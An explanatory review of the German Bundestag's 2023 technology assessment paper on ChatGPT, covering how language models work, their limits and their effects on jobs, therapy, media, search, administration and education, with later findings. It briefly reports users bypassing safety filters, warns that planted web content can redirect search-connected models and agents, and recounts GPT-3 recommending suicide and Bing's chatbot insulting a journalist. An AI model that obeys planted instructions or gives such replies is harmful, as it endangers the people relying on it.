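# The German Bundestag's 2023 technology assessment paper on ChatGPT and language models

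## What parliament commissioned and how the paper explains language models

Steffen Albrecht's *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (2023) is a study of ChatGPT and related systems for the German parliament, the Bundestag. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) published it as background paper no. 26 on 21 April 2023, less than five months after the US company OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run TAB under contract since 1990 to advise parliament on scientific and technical change. Technology assessment is research on the likely social effects of a technology, intended to inform political decisions. Albrecht explained in *ChatGPT als doppelte Herausforderung für die Wissenschaft* (2024) that its practitioners examine benefits, risks and ways of influencing further development, and try to counter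 hype.

The Bundestag's research committee steers TAB through a group that has one member from each parliamentary party and works by consensus, according to TAB's annual report for 2023. The committee ordered the ChatGPT study on 10 February 2023 and allowed two months for it. It wanted the study to cover technical, social and ethical effects, with a special focus on schools, universities and vocational training, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023).

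Albrecht had two months, which was too short to commission the external expert reports that TAB usually uses. He searched the literature, held two online workshops with other technology assessment specialists and went to public events on ChatGPT. There was little research on anything but the technical questions, so he drew on the press and social media more than TAB normally does. He compared this to crowdsourcing, since collecting a lot of knowledge and critical questions quickly mattered more than having settled evidence. With few exceptions, he included nothing from after 24 March 2023.

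This is also why the paper offers questions rather than options for action. The technology was young and changing quickly, so Albrecht chose to identify what parliament should keep watching. GPT-4, the successor model, had come out ten days before his cut-off, and OpenAI had published no technical details about it. The paper was TAB's most requested publication of 2023, with 8,862 downloads, and the experience encouraged TAB to introduce a short format for urgent topics.

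### From a line of text to an answer

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text. Albrecht explains how it works by following a user's input through it from start to finish.

The system first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one numerically. These numbers enter the first layer of the network. Each layer consists of nodes, which are mathematical functions that weight and combine numbers from the previous layer and pass on the result. The developers choose the functions and how the nodes connect, and training sets the weights, which are the model's parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers.

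Older language networks worked through a sentence in sequence. The transformer, which a Google team presented in 2017, processes a whole sentence or even a paragraph at once. Its attention mechanism takes account of connections between words that are far apart. In "The report that the committee ordered in February is late", the report is late, although "February" is much closer to "late". Attention lets the network put more weight on the distant word. Probably as important, processing everything at once suits graphics processors, which calculate in parallel, so a data centre could now train much larger models on much more text.

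The last layer produces a single word, or more exactly a token. The system adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one, until the reply is complete. The selection is partly random, and OpenAI let registered users set the degree of randomness themselves. The same question can therefore produce different answers, which Albrecht later counted as a serious defect for scientific use.

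In pretraining, the first of two training phases, the model learns to continue unlabelled text. Albrecht compares this task to autocomplete on a smartphone. GPT-3's training data consisted of a large collection of web pages, other pages linked by users of forums such as Reddit, digitised books and Wikipedia articles. According to Albrecht, nobody graded these sources as reliable or correct. ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021.

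The second phase is fine-tuning with human feedback. People wrote example answers to prompts, and also compared and rated several answers from the system. OpenAI used the ratings to build another model, which then trained the actual one automatically. Albrecht classes the whole procedure as supervised learning. That fits the example answers better than the ratings, because learning from a score is normally classed as reinforcement learning, a separate method. The distinction became more important later, when much of the progress came from reinforcement learning. Albrecht did see that the second phase mattered, and he cites Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's developers, on the large positive effect of the conversational data.

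OpenAI added a separate filter model that checks the chatbot's output for hate speech or glorification of violence. Users still got around the safeguards easily, and Albrecht found reports that they did the same with GPT-4.

Language models depend on a great deal of human work, most of it unpaid or badly paid. The people who wrote the web pages and books used in pretraining received nothing for it. For the filter model, OpenAI used a contractor whose workers, including some in Kenya, sorted material, some of it very distressing. They earned less than two dollars an hour, according to a *Time* magazine report that Albrecht cites. He treats this as a question of social sustainability and notes that the earlier ImageNet picture database, which made much of the progress in image recognition possible, also relied on online pieceworkers.

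### What parameter count leaves out

Albrecht charts the development of language models by their number of parameters, and the paper's summary also emphasizes size. Dividing the training tokens by the parameters in his table of eleven large models gives a different impression.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | 530 billion | 339 billion | 0.6 |
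| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Luminous-supreme | Aleph Alpha | 70 billion | 588 billion | 8.4 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA | Meta | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so Chinchilla needed almost twice as much as GPT-3 despite being smaller (70 × 1,400 against 175 × 300).

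Chinchilla's developers reported in 2022 that it beat both GPT-3 and Gopher, a model four times its size, on a wide range of tests. Albrecht mentions that Luminous-supreme, from the German company Aleph Alpha, did better than GPT-3 on some tests, such as those of logical inference. A parameter count indicates how much a network could store, but little about how well it was trained. It can also be a poor guide to the computation involved. Google's GLaM has 1.2 trillion parameters, spread over several smaller connected networks, but by Google's account needed about a third of GPT-3's training energy. Albrecht acknowledges that ability depends on data and computation as well as size, that nobody understands the interplay in detail, and that some abilities get worse in larger models.

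The summary mistakenly says that "the model underlying ChatGPT" has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In chapter 2, these figures describe GPT-3, and ChatGPT is based on a later family of models, GPT-3.5, whose size the chapter does not give. Albrecht repeated the figures in 2024 and explicitly attributed them to GPT-3.5. The error does not affect his argument, but a member of parliament who read only the summary would have come away with figures for the wrong model.

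### The electricity for one training run

The main estimate Albrecht reports for training GPT-3 is 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, about what 400 average German households use in a year. He also cites a research group's estimate of 189 megawatt-hours and a figure of 1,404 from a speaker at a Berlin conference in January 2023. The estimates differ because they use different calculation methods and because outsiders do not know all the relevant quantities. Another group calculated emissions from the number of computing operations instead of electricity use and arrived at 224 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, compared with 552 tonnes in the main estimate.

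A model's emissions also depend on how clean its electricity is. Training BLOOM, an open model of about GPT-3's size from a publicly funded research collaboration, used 433 megawatt-hours and caused 30 tonnes of emissions. That is a third of GPT-3's electricity but about an eighteenth of its emissions, so each megawatt-hour produced about a sixth of the emissions. Where a company trains its model may therefore matter more for the climate than the model's size. Albrecht gives no figure for the energy used to run the models, which was unknown in 2023.

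### Limits, and how they look in 2026

The paper's summary describes the limits of language models as inherent in the systems or their architecture, while Chapter 3 more cautiously describes the findings as provisional. There are four limits, apart from bias and the drift of long conversations, which belong with the applications.

The first limitation the paper describes is weak logic and arithmetic. When asked whether 10 kg of iron or 10 kg of feathers weighs more, ChatGPT chose the iron. Several studies found wrong calculations, especially with large numbers, and in all of them the system presented wrong answers as correct. Albrecht found this unsurprising for a model trained mainly on text. OpenAI had already released an update to improve the arithmetic, but he had no opportunity to check it. A year after ChatGPT's release, Albrecht still considered progress gradual and within the limits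 of the earlier systems.

This part of the paper is now out of date. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that better prediction in pretraining has come with advances in reasoning and mathematics. AI systems now also write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The models of 2023 were weak at logic, but training on language does not make a model bad at mathematics, since newer models still begin by learning to predict text.

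Albrecht listed the coupling of language models with specialised systems for calculation and facts as a foreseeable development, such as the plugin that passed ChatGPT users' questions to the search engine Wolfram Alpha. Similarly, a proof in Lean is reliable because a separate program has checked it, so nobody has to trust the model's fluency.

The second limit is fabrication, plausible output with no basis in fact. Albrecht reports that specialists call this "Halluzinieren", but that a critic named Bergstrom objects to the term because it treats a result of design decisions as a pathology. Developers build a chatbot to give an answer, so it gives one, even if it has to invent references. Albrecht offers "Fabulieren" as an alternative. He also cites a study of pretrained models in which the larger ones gave truthful answers less often, presumably because they had also learned people's errors.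 Bergstrom doubted that more time or effort would solve the problem and thought that a solution would require new approaches in AI research.

Other researchers were already trying to reduce false answers. Albrecht listed approaches such as adding formalised knowledge to the training data and having people judge whether answers are true. He also recorded the complaint that the systems don't show users when they lack knowledge. A year after ChatGPT's release, he still found that they usually reply even when they have no suitable answer, and that some of the references they give are fictitious.

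The third limit is dated training data. A model trained on material up to September 2021 has no information about events in 2022. Albrecht noted that giving the model access to a search engine or database while it answers can remedy this, but that it also creates a new weakness, because an attacker can place manipulated content on a web page for the system to find. He also worried more generally that a model built on past patterns might have a conservative effect on its users.

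The last limit is that experts know how the network is built but still cannot explain or predict what it will do. Albrecht gives the example of certain rare strings of characters that caused ChatGPT to respond with refusals, insults or nonsense. The researchers who discovered the strings suspected that they had got into the training data by accident. Without a theory of why a model works, correcting a fault is largely trial and error. The companies do not dispute this today. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes from a process that is simpler than conventional software design and "less interpretable". Kaplan (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Pachocki has proposed that developers set common limits and not cross them until they can better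 understand and monitor their models.

### Parrots, and whether size pays

A dispute about what these systems are underlies the list of limits, and Albrecht presents two sides. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors use the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that string words together by statistical pattern, without reference to meaning. Bender considers even the term "language model" misleading, because the network represents only the texts in its training data and not language as a whole. Other researchers attribute the apparent ability to interpret a task to the very large number of parameters and amount of data, and expect even larger models to gain further abilities.

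Albrecht takes no side when he introduces the dispute. Later he leans towards the first camp, though not consistently. In discussing the strengths of transformers, he credits them with grasping "certain abstract relationships", such as the sense of an ambiguous word. Four pages later, he reports the view that they cannot form abstractions, such as general laws about the things their texts describe, and adds his own view that they cannot understand their answers in the human sense. In 2024 he called these systems language models, not knowledge models.

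Both camps agree that language models are trained to predict. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, of a very large body of data, and Bender could accept that description. The camps disagree about what good prediction requires. A model can better predict the next line of a proof if it has picked up some of the rules of proof, and at some point the difference between that and knowing the rules becomes hard to state. "Parrot" is a poor description of systems that write proofs a computer can check, but checking their proofs gives no evidence about whether they understand anything in Albrecht's human sense.

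Following Bender and her co-authors, Albrecht also questioned whether enlarging the models to the technical or financial limit made sense, because the expected progress would not justify the money and resources. The best available evidence on this is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, analysed OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity went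 from shrinking by some 2% a year to shrinking by 14%.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that the curve bent suddenly because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, with two years of research and surplus computing power to apply. That seems plausible, and it would mean the acceleration was specific to OpenAI. It gives little support to Albrecht's doubt, since on this account too, larger training runs improved prediction once OpenAI got them to work. But the loss figures were published without parameter counts or costs, so we cannot use them to separate the effect of size from that of better methods, or to judge whether the gains were worth the electricity, which was half of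 Bender's point.

In the years before 2026, loss hardly changed, but the models improved a great deal. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan notes that loss does not measure the effects of this second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Albrecht could have anticipated this in 2023 from Fedus's remark about the conversational data, but he singled out three other trends for the future: models that also handle images and sound, links with other computer systems, and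 smaller models that need less energy.

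## Uses and effects in offices, health care, media and public administration

In early 2023 hardly anyone had experience with language models in everyday use, so Albrecht worked with scenarios, each a sketch of one possible use with its benefits and risks. Because he attached no dates or probabilities, later events can test only the judgements within a scenario, such as who would feel the effects at work or whether a chatbot could help someone with depression, and not the scenario itself.

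According to a general rule of thumb in the paper's summary, people can use these systems responsibly only where they can judge the quality of the output or where factual accuracy matters less. The systems' usefulness therefore depends largely on how much effort it takes to judge the output.

### Office assistants and jobs

By the time Albrecht wrote the paper, Microsoft and Google had announced AI assistants for their office software. The assistants use language models to interpret instructions in ordinary language. In Microsoft's example, an employee asks the system to tell the team how the product strategy has changed, and it drafts an update from the morning's meetings, e-mails and chats. To do this, it needs access to the employee's data and to the functions of the office programs.

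OpenAI gave ChatGPT similar access to other companies' online services in late March 2023, through plugins. One plugin connected it to Zapier, a service that links online tools by rules, so that a new calendar entry can trigger a message to a project team, for example. With this plugin, ChatGPT could send e-mails as well as write them. Albrecht also noted that OpenAI was building a platform like an app store, and that people could come to use other firms' services, and place orders with them, through ChatGPT.

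Plugins were a forerunner of today's agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in many steps. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a current model, describes engineering work that runs for days and involves hundreds of subordinate agents. The manipulated web pages that Albrecht warned about matter more with agents, because a planted instruction can do more harm in a system that acts than in one that only writes.

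Companies expected assistants to make them more efficient. Albrecht was cautious about this because earlier systems such as IBM's Watson had disappointed and firms would have to pay for the technology and staff training. He expected work to change, profoundly in some sectors, but not to disappear, since besides writing code, programmers prepare it for reuse and check its quality, and besides writing articles, journalists research and put events in context. The effects would now extend to highly qualified people, such as programmers, analysts and lawyers. He worried less about lost jobs than about growing competition and stress.

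Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists he cited for this expectation, has since examined it with US payroll data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no economy-wide job losses linked to AI. But in June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

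The 19% is the gap between the more exposed occupations and the others, not a fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81), so roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and the declines were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to support their own work.

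Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or control for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was widely used. The data come from the payroll company ADP, which serves one in six US workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) lists studies that disagree, including one that associates AI exposure with rising employment in US sectors. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Chandar himself that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in an official household survey.

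The pattern in Germany is similar but weaker. In October 2026, the employment research institute IAB reported no general slump in occupations strongly affected by AI. For young workers, it found a negative link that was growing but still small compared with the effect of the weak economy. In 2025, 31% of employees in Germany had used AI at work, according to a study cited by IAB (2026). Members of the Bundestag have asked the government whether the decline in entry-level positions observed in Switzerland might also be emerging in Germany.

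So far, Albrecht's expectation holds for employment as a whole. He also named plausible occupations, but he overlooked age when he asked which sectors and social strata would lose out. The researchers at Stanford suggest that age matters because young employees bring mostly knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which a language model can also supply, while their older colleagues have learned from practice.

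His argument that a job has too many parts for a machine to take over has weakened. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for the previous version.

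The index leaves out projects that require client contact or physical work, so it covers only part of what a freelancer does. A success rate of 41% also does not mean 41% fewer freelancers, partly because a client who hands everything to the agent still has to find out which three in five results are unusable, and that takes time and often expertise.

### Chatbots for people with mental health problems

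Therapy chatbots existed before ChatGPT, mostly as phone apps that followed fixed rules or used models trained only for therapy. Albrecht considered chatbots that use a general language model instead. Their ability to converse could give people who live far from a therapist a first point of contact. Some people might also confide in a machine more readily than in a person, particularly if they had felt stigmatised in medical consultations. In one study, members of an online support community found feedback written with a language model empathetic, although people had checked it before it went out.

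Without such a check, the replies are hard to control. Albrecht reports that GPT-3 once recommended suicide to users. Safeguards had since improved, but developers still cannot guarantee what the model will write to someone in distress, because it generates words by probability. An app also has no connection to the people around the user, who would have to help in a crisis.

Long conversations can also make a chatbot's replies erratic. In February 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose asked the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing about its feelings and wishes. Over the exchange, it wrote about destructive acts, insulted him and declared its love. Albrecht attributes this to Roose's manipulative questions and to path dependency. The model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so small deviations can build up over many rounds. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to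 five rounds, later fifteen. Such limits would be more of a problem in therapy than in a search engine.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's results uncritically and act on them, makes bad advice more dangerous. Research on how people work with machines suggests that the bias is most likely when users cannot see how a result came about. Albrecht thought that ChatGPT's fluency and fame would strengthen it, and he called the use of language models in this field highly problematic and risky. He also objected that developers start from the shortage of therapy places, for which a chatbot is an obvious remedy, rather than from the illnesses and their causes, which might include stress from technology.

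The first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot gave a more favourable result than Albrecht might have expected. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), symptoms in all three groups fell more among people using the chatbot, Therabot, than among those on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) adds that participants felt they could trust it about as much as a human professional. It gives the number of participants as 106, presumably the half who received the chatbot straight away.

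A waiting list is a weak comparison because the people on it receive no treatment, but for many patients it is the realistic alternative. The trial does not show whether chatbots might lead to cuts in professional therapy, a concern Albrecht took from the German Ethics Council. It also provides little evidence about rare, serious harms. Even if none of the 106 users had been seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be unacceptable in an app with a million users. Participants' trust in the system is reassuring only if its advice is good, because trust also contributes to automation bias.

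The researchers built Therabot for treatment. They point out that companion chatbots can be very engaging but have not been trained or evaluated for clinical symptoms. People use general systems for treatment anyway. ÖAW-ITA's *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a briefing for the Austrian parliament updated in November 2024, mentions chatbots as a cheap substitute for psychotherapy and advises against generative AI in most professional settings. The trial supports an exception to that advice for purpose-built chatbots but does not contradict Albrecht's warning about ChatGPT itself.

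### Automated journalism and public debate

Media companies have published automatically written articles since about 2010, but these required structured data such as sports results or weather readings. Language models can also work from unstructured text. Albrecht expected publishers to use these models to save money and to reach small audiences, for example with local news, translations or versions in simple language.

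Media organisations' first attempts to write with AI went badly. From November 2022 the US website CNET used an AI system to write articles on personal finance, without labelling them. Most contained errors, some contained passages plagiarised from other journalists, and CNET stopped after other media reported on the practice. The publisher of *Men's Health* did label its AI articles, but experts still found mistakes in one about a health problem. Bayerischer Rundfunk, the public broadcaster in Bavaria, tried GPT-3 for information boxes on climate change. Its staff had to check so many invented details that they found it easier and faster to research and write the text themselves.

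The broadcaster gained nothing from GPT-3 because its newsroom checked everything the model wrote. Someone who doesn't care whether a text is true can skip the checking and keep all of the savings. Albrecht reports that an OpenAI employee saw this pattern during tests of GPT-3, when the most common harmful use was advertising spam.

Machine-written text soon created problems for people who review submissions or are responsible for their quality. After ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers help each other, received large numbers of machine-written answers that looked plausible but were wrong, and it banned such answers until further notice. Albrecht notes elsewhere that code is comparatively easy to check, but someone would still have had to check every answer. The number of short stories submitted to Clarkesworld, a science fiction publisher, grew exponentially from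 December 2022, and the publisher eventually stopped accepting submissions.

Albrecht also expected language models to aid disinformation, because they make campaigns cheaper and can make the texts more effective. Facebook users in one experiment could hardly tell ChatGPT's posts from human ones, though he considered the experiment ethically dubious because it was not transparent to them. Readers would have to assess a text's content because they could no longer judge it partly by its form. He therefore thought that trust in public debate could suffer even if nobody intended to deceive. The experts he followed considered the available countermeasures, from automatic detection to media education, inadequate.

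Some steps in this argument are better supported than others. The fall in cost is hard to dispute, and the Facebook experiment supports the claim that people cannot recognise machine-written posts, but it did not measure whether they trust other posts less as a result. ÖAW-ITA repeats the warning about democracy even more strongly, but its briefing cites Albrecht's paper and was written with the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Albrecht was less worried about journalism, because he thought the work was too varied for a machine to replace journalists and many newsrooms had already cut as far as they could.

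### Searching with a chatbot

A conventional search engine collects web pages, stores a copy of their content and returns a list of links. In 2021 researchers at Google proposed replacing the stored copy with a language model that answers questions directly, cites its sources and presents several points of view. Albrecht found that the chatbots of 2023 resembled this proposal but had trouble with the sources.

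He expected users to like a written answer, since most of them look only at the first few results. He was more doubtful about specialist questions. Fabrication and outdated training data are worse in a search engine than in a writing tool, because people who are searching usually don't know the answer and so can't easily spot a wrong one. Search therefore fails the summary's rule of thumb almost by definition.

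Search companies train a language model once but pay to run it for every query, and a chatbot's answer cost up to ten times as much as a conventional search. Google had about 90% of the market and took almost $40 billion a quarter from search and related advertising. Microsoft's Bing had 3%, so it had much less to lose. Albrecht concluded that, unless the technology became cheaper, companies would offer chat answers only for some queries or some customers. He also feared that competition would lead them to test the technology less carefully.

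Publishers depend on search engines to send them readers. If a chatbot has already answered a reader's question, the publisher loses the visit and the income from it. On the effects on society, Albrecht adopted Chirag Shah and Emily Bender's argument that searching does more than find facts. People who go through a list of sources also see the context of a claim and practise judging it.

These effects are more closely connected than Albrecht's list suggests. A chatbot that keeps readers away from publishers reduces the income of the people whose writing it will later need. Meanwhile, machine-written text takes up a growing share of the web. Albrecht gives a small example of where this can lead. Google's chatbot Bard told a user that Google had shut it down, several online media reported this absurd reply, and Bing's chatbot then passed the false report on to its users as information.

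### Public administration and equal treatment

Albrecht set the highest requirements for courts and public authorities because their decisions have serious consequences for people. In the legal field, he considered summarising documents and drafting contract clauses realistic uses, although data protection and lawyers' professional liability were obstacles. His scenario for public administration is a chatbot that answers citizens' questions.

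The city of Heidelberg already had a citizens' assistant called LUMI, based on Aleph Alpha's Luminous. Federal authorities were testing ChatGPT but did not use it on their websites. The research ministry had used it once to answer a written question from a member of parliament, and disclosed this only afterwards.

The main benefit would be language that people understand. German public bodies have to provide some of their online information in *Leichte Sprache*, a simplified German with its own rules, but translation is laborious and most offer only the minimum. ChatGPT can imitate a simpler style, but because it works with probabilities, it may not reliably follow the rules of *Leichte Sprache*. Albrecht adds that authorities might use the tool to avoid making their own communication more inclusive. People who rely on such a service cannot choose when they need it, so even a short outage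 can have serious consequences.

He demanded that any system contributing to decisions produce the same result from the same input, which language models did not do. Reducing their randomness would help, but two citizens with identical cases will rarely describe them in identical words, so even a repeatable system may treat them differently. He also demanded that someone be able to follow how a decision came about, which is harder to achieve. He argued that most drivers don't understand their cars, but regulation and competent specialists ensure that cars work reliably, and the same should apply to a chatbot that prepares or checks tax returns.

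Different treatment becomes discrimination when it follows characteristics such as gender, religion or disability. Albrecht defines bias as a distorted representation of certain categories, and traces it to several stages of development:

- **Training texts.** Researchers found prejudice about gender, religion and ethnicity in certain groups on Reddit, whose users' links had helped to determine the training data.
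- **Filters.** Developers who remove undesirable language may also remove the way marginalised groups speak.
- **The model itself.** Some network designs and methods of generating text seem to favour bias, though research on this was at an early stage.
- **Tests.** A benchmark made mostly of standard language gives a lower score to a model that represents other varieties well.

Cleaning the training texts would therefore not be enough, and he doubted that anyone could do it thoroughly, since much prejudice is implicit and hard to detect. Researchers gave ChatGPT the questions from the German voting guide Wahl-O-Mat and found a pro-environmental, left-liberal leaning, but nobody could determine whether this came from the training texts or from the later fine-tuning.

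Albrecht distinguishes three kinds of harm. The system can spread stereotypes about a group or leave it out altogether, which affects how others see its members. It can also affect the treatment people receive. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because automatic translation had turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them" in Hebrew. They released him after the mistake was discovered. Albrecht acknowledges that the mistranslation was also a plain error, caused by the system's poor representation of Arabic. Finally, the misuse of personal data poses a greater risk to people who are already vulnerable.

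If a language model works worse for some groups, the gap can widen. A group that gets poor answers uses the system less, so the developers receive less feedback from it and the next version improves mainly for everyone else. ChatGPT worked best in English, and Albrecht feared that small languages would be further disadvantaged. Iceland's government worked with OpenAI on GPT-4 to help preserve Icelandic.

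## Effects on schools, universities and research

Albrecht gave education and research a separate chapter because the committee had a special interest in the field and because the study was formally part of TAB's existing project on AI in education. The debate about ChatGPT was also most intense in schools and universities. Training events for teachers drew record attendance, and commentators announced the end of the term paper. Albrecht found the attention surprising, because a system that invents facts is not an obvious choice for such a sensitive field.

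Researchers had shown that ChatGPT could pass standardised examinations in medicine, law and computer science. It failed the Bavarian Abitur, the school-leaving examination, and a bachelor's thesis written almost entirely with its help failed for "serious defects". Albrecht had little evidence of how people learned with ChatGPT beyond pupils' accounts in the press. He called these anecdotal and warned that journalists might have taken them out of context. He left out primary schools, where only a few interested teachers had joined the debate, and found little on vocational training, although the committee had asked about it.

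### A tutor that also does the homework

One pupil kept asking ChatGPT for a more detailed explanation until the material made sense. Another gave it routine work to have more time for thinking, and a third copied its answers to English homework when lazy or short of time. Albrecht added that the system could suggest an essay structure, set practice questions with model answers, or act as a personal coach for learners who knew how to instruct it. Quizlet, an online vocabulary trainer, was already using it to build a tutor that adapts to a learner's progress.

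Critics warned that learners might rely so heavily on help from language models that they never learned to find and judge information or to express themselves in writing, which also matters for personal development. Albrecht doubted that this would happen on a large scale. He argued that motivating learners is part of a teacher's job and that teachers can supervise some of the work in class. He also assumed that most learners are motivated and understand why they have to go through the steps of learning.

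A field experiment gives reason to doubt that motivation is enough. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, and IHK, the German chamber of industry and commerce, cites it from the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook*. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school practised mathematics with their usual materials, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutor version that gave hints and held back the answer. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. In a later examination without AI, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with their usual materials, while those who had used the tutor version did about as well as that group.

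The tutor version prevented the harm, but it did not improve examination results, even though pupils' practice scores had more than doubled. High practice scores are a poor sign of learning when the machine does part of the work. The experiment covered one subject over a few sessions, so it cannot show what years of use would do. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schule*, a German research synthesis, deliberately traces the broad lines of the debate because the technology changes so fast that individual results are highly provisional.

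The same caution applies to a positive finding from vocational training. *KI erweitert das Aufgabenspektrum angehender IT-Fachkräfte*, from the federal institute for vocational training (BIBB), reports that AI improved the performance of 673 IT apprentices even on tasks that went beyond the content of their training. This may be all that matters to an employer, but it doesn't mean the apprentices learned more, as the Turkish pupils' practice scores show. Fütterer, Steinhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *KI in der Bildung*, treat the problem as one of self-regulated learning and want to move pupils from depending on AI to acting for themselves.

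### What teachers save

Teachers could use ChatGPT to plan lessons and to write exercises, examples and quizzes. Albrecht found it especially interesting that ChatGPT could produce one text at several levels of difficulty, because teachers otherwise have to write each version by hand. They would still have to select and check the results, since the system was not tailored to their curriculum. Most participants in the debate wanted to work with the technology rather than ban it, though he noted that they might not represent teachers in general.

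The 2023 paper called it far-fetched that pupils might hand in machine-written texts for another machine to mark, because it considered automatic essay marking beyond the systems of the time and because examination regulations usually require a human examiner. That idea now looks less remote. According to *Schule und KI* (2026), a survey by the German digital industry's association Bitkom, 58% of teachers use AI for school purposes, including correcting class tests. Bitkom's members sell such technology, but the figure is plausible. The Telekom-Stiftung (2025), a foundation that analysed the use of AI in German schools, found them still largely experimenting with general tools such as ChatGPT. It expects suggested corrections to reduce teachers' workload, mainly in standardised tests. A teacher who only takes suggestions remains the examiner. But automation bias makes it likely that teachers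 will accept nearly all of them, and it is then harder to say how much of the judgement is still theirs.

### Examinations after the essay

Examiners cannot observe knowledge or reasoning directly, so in most subjects they judge them through students' writing. A coherent essay used to be decent evidence that its author had thought about the subject, but it no longer is, because ChatGPT can produce one. Albrecht expected the greatest difficulty at universities, where teachers know their students less well than at school.

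The Bundestag's 2023 technology assessment paper reviewed possible defences against machine-written text and found most of them inadequate. Developers had already produced many detection programs, but these had not proved effective. Researchers expected an arms race between generators and detectors, and discussed watermarks, hidden patterns that the generator would put into its text. A Bavarian centre for remote examinations advised against using detectors because nobody could check how they worked, so their results would not hold up legally, and because of data protection objections.

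Detectors have improved since Albrecht's paper. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of many lengths and genres. The best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates near zero, even on short passages and on texts that other software had reworked to look human. The open-source detector did worse than the commercial ones. Albrecht's general verdict on detectors is therefore out of date, although it still applies to some of them.

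The legal objection to detectors has held up better. Plagiarism software identifies the copied source, so anyone can compare the two texts, whereas an AI detector gives only a score that an accused student cannot refute. Even a 1% false-positive rate would mean 100 false accusations among 10,000 honest essays. Many essays also combine human and machine work. If a student had the idea and a model improved the sentences, an examiner cannot judge the student's ability from a correct detection.

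Without reliable proof, a ban is hard to enforce. Handwritten examinations keep the chatbot out of the room but put some learners at a disadvantage. Secure computer rooms, or video supervision for online examinations, take a lot of effort. This left three alternatives that specialists were discussing:

- **Permitted use.** The examiner allows ChatGPT as an aid and sets the task accordingly.
- **Documented working.** Students record or explain how they arrived at the text, and this counts as part of the task.
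- **Oral examination.** Students answer questions in addition to handing in written work.

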